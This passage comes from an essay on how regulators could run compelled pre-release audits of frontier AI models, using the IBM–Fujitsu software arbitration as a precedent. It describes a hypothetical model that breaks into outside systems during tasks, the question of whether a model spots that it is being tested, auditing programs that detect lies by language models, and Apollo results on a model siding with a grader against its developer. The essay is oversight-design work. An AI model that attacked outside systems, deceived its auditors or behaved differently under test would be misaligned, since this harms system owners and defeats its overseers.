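But a thorough investigation would require much more access than Fujitsu had. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to find out how those parts affected the model's behavior. IBM never had to let Fujitsu question its programmers or run an experiment on how it wrote its software.

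The Justice Department, under the 1956 decree, was the only outsider with powers over IBM comparable to those an AI auditor would have. The history is therefore a more useful precedent for a regulator that appoints expert auditors than for a researcher who wants an independent right of access.

How much access an auditor needs also depends on the question it is trying to answer. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditing program improved the estimate more than access to the model's internals did. A developer that refused to open its model could still support a good audit of this kind by offering free queries and computing power.

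The third experiment tested how well auditing programs could detect lies by four language models. For two of the models, nearly all the benefit of deeper access came from the layer closest to the output. The programs scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds. Deeper access did not reliably close this gap and sometimes widened it. These results come from three narrow tasks, so they don't establish the right level of access for every audit, but they are evidence against giving every auditor the weights by default.

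### A secured facility for an unreleased model

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that can operate a computer for hours without supervision, and a law lets a regulator order an audit first. The regulator wants to know whether the model will break into other people's systems when it gets stuck on a task. It decides to use the rules of Fujitsu's secured facility for the audit.

The auditor asks for the model, the tools it will have in normal use, a version with fewer safeguards, and transcripts of any break-ins during training. Under one of the old rules, IBM didn't have to deliver anything before general release. That rule would stop the audit at this point, so the regulator has to drop it.

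Like the arbitrators, the regulator appoints an independent administrator. The administrator controls what enters and leaves, and the auditor does the testing. This should make a developer more willing to accept an auditor it didn't choose, because the auditor can't decide alone what to take out.

The auditor names six staff members. Like Fujitsu's readers, they must stay away from competing work, so they can't work for another developer during the audit or for a year afterward. But an audit can't separate readers from writers as Fujitsu did, because whoever writes the report needs to see the evidence to judge what it means.

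The model stays on the developer's computers during an audit, since moving the weights would add a risk of theft. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends clean rooms, time limits, query limits and monitored sessions for the most sensitive technical information. It cites as a precedent the work of Apollo Research, an AI evaluator that had a query limit when it read the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models. In a compulsory audit, the administrator should monitor the sessions so that the developer doesn't see the auditor's questions.

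Google and several partners have shown how hardware could do part of the administrator's job. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. AVERI, an auditing research institute led by Brundage, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that its software managed the submission, approval and running of the confidential material.

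The test ran in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. Google and AVERI both had to approve a run before it could start. The hardware then produced evidence that the enclave was running the approved code, and the encrypted questions and model weights went in. AVERI tested the model without seeing the weights or revealing its questions to Google.

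The arrangement still depended partly on trusting Google. MINT Research reports that AVERI accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code, and that Google's own services signed the evidence about what was running. The model fitted on a single chip, which a large frontier model would not. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score. The pilot shows that two parties can keep secrets from each other during a test, but the auditor in this example also has to tell the public something.

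Fujitsu's staff could learn what they needed by reading, but an AI auditor has to run the model, probably many times. If the model attacks no outside system in 1,000 realistic tasks, the auditor can rule out an attack rate above about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. If customers used the model a million times a day, that rate would still allow about 3,000 attacks daily. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million runs without an attack, even if the model behaved the same way in tests as in real use.

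Now suppose the model attacks an outside system in four of the 1,000 tasks. The auditor will want to change those tasks to see what triggered the attacks, check whether the model had identified them as tests, and search the training transcripts for similar cases. Nobody could have listed all these requests at the start. The agreed scope of the OpenAI investigation excluded how the behavior arose during training. An audit with the same limit could report the four attacks but not look for their cause in the model's training.

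Fujitsu could take out only the kinds of information on the arbitrators' list. An audit needs the opposite rule, because its most important finding may be one that nobody expected. The auditor should be able to publish any conclusion outside the categories the regulator has excluded in advance, such as the model's architecture, private data or instructions for an attack.

The administrator checks the draft against those categories. The sentence "The model attacked outside systems in four of 1,000 tasks" reveals nothing about the model's design, so the administrator approves it unchanged. A sentence explaining which training reward encouraged the attacks might help a competitor. The administrator could have the auditor write instead that a flaw in training probably contributed, and note in the report that some details have been left out.

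A standing panel like Mnookin and Jones would also be useful for audit disputes, because a developer could use up the whole audit period by arguing about one transcript. But their rulings were final because IBM and Fujitsu had agreed to be bound by them. A developer that never consented would have a good argument for court review, so the panel could make quick interim rulings and leave the rest to a judge.

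IBM had a reason to keep its interfaces fairly stable, since its customers' programs depended on them, but an AI model's behavior can change with a little more training. Apollo took versions of an OpenAI model saved at different points in its training, trained them a little further, and tested them. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the automated grader against the developer's preferences 40 percent of the time, and a later version did so 87 percent of the time, according to MINT Research. The audit report therefore has to identify the exact version tested. The developer must tell the administrator about later changes, and the panel decides which ones require new tests.

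An auditor needs protection from lawsuits over an approved report, similar to Fujitsu's immunity for approved survey sheets. The law should also set a publication date, because a government that orders an audit may not want the public to read it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

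### The 120-day rule and a model release

IBM's European deadline for new hardware fell 120 days after the announcement or at general availability, whichever came first. Fortune (2026) says OpenAI's GPT-5.6 debuted on July 9, 2026. If OpenAI announced and released the model that day, the same deadline would have required it to give auditors access on July 9, when customers got it too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) recommends more than 20 business days for the deepest evaluations. An audit of that length would have ended no earlier than August 6, after customers had used the model for four weeks.

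The result would be much worse if a drafter copied the 120 days but left out the words about availability. OpenAI could then have waited until November 6 to admit an auditor, and the report would have appeared in early December, almost five months after the release. It could still have warned people who were using the model, but it couldn't have influenced the decision to release it. A PCM that got its information four months late lost some sales but could make others later, whereas a late audit can't undo harm the model has already caused.

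A legislature could instead require access 120 days before release. For GPT-5.6, access would have started on March 11. But the final version may not have existed by then, and Apollo's results suggest that an earlier version could have behaved quite differently. If the developer had to freeze the model for the whole period, the finished model and any safety improvements in it would go unused for four months.

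The audit in this example needs weeks rather than months, but that is still longer than developers usually allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) reports that outside organizations had rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. The US government has cut a mandatory 90-day review to a voluntary 30-day window, according to the technology news site TNW. Thirty days contain about 21 business days, so an auditor could barely finish a 20-day evaluation if everything worked on the first day and the developer never disputed a request.

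A better rule would bar release until 25 business days after the administrator confirms that the auditor has working access to the final version. A developer that was slow to provide access would then delay its own launch, whereas late disclosure under IBM's undertaking hurt IBM's competitors. A slow auditor could also hold up a product under this rule, so the audit should end on the 25th day unless the panel finds that the developer obstructed it or that the tests have revealed a serious danger.
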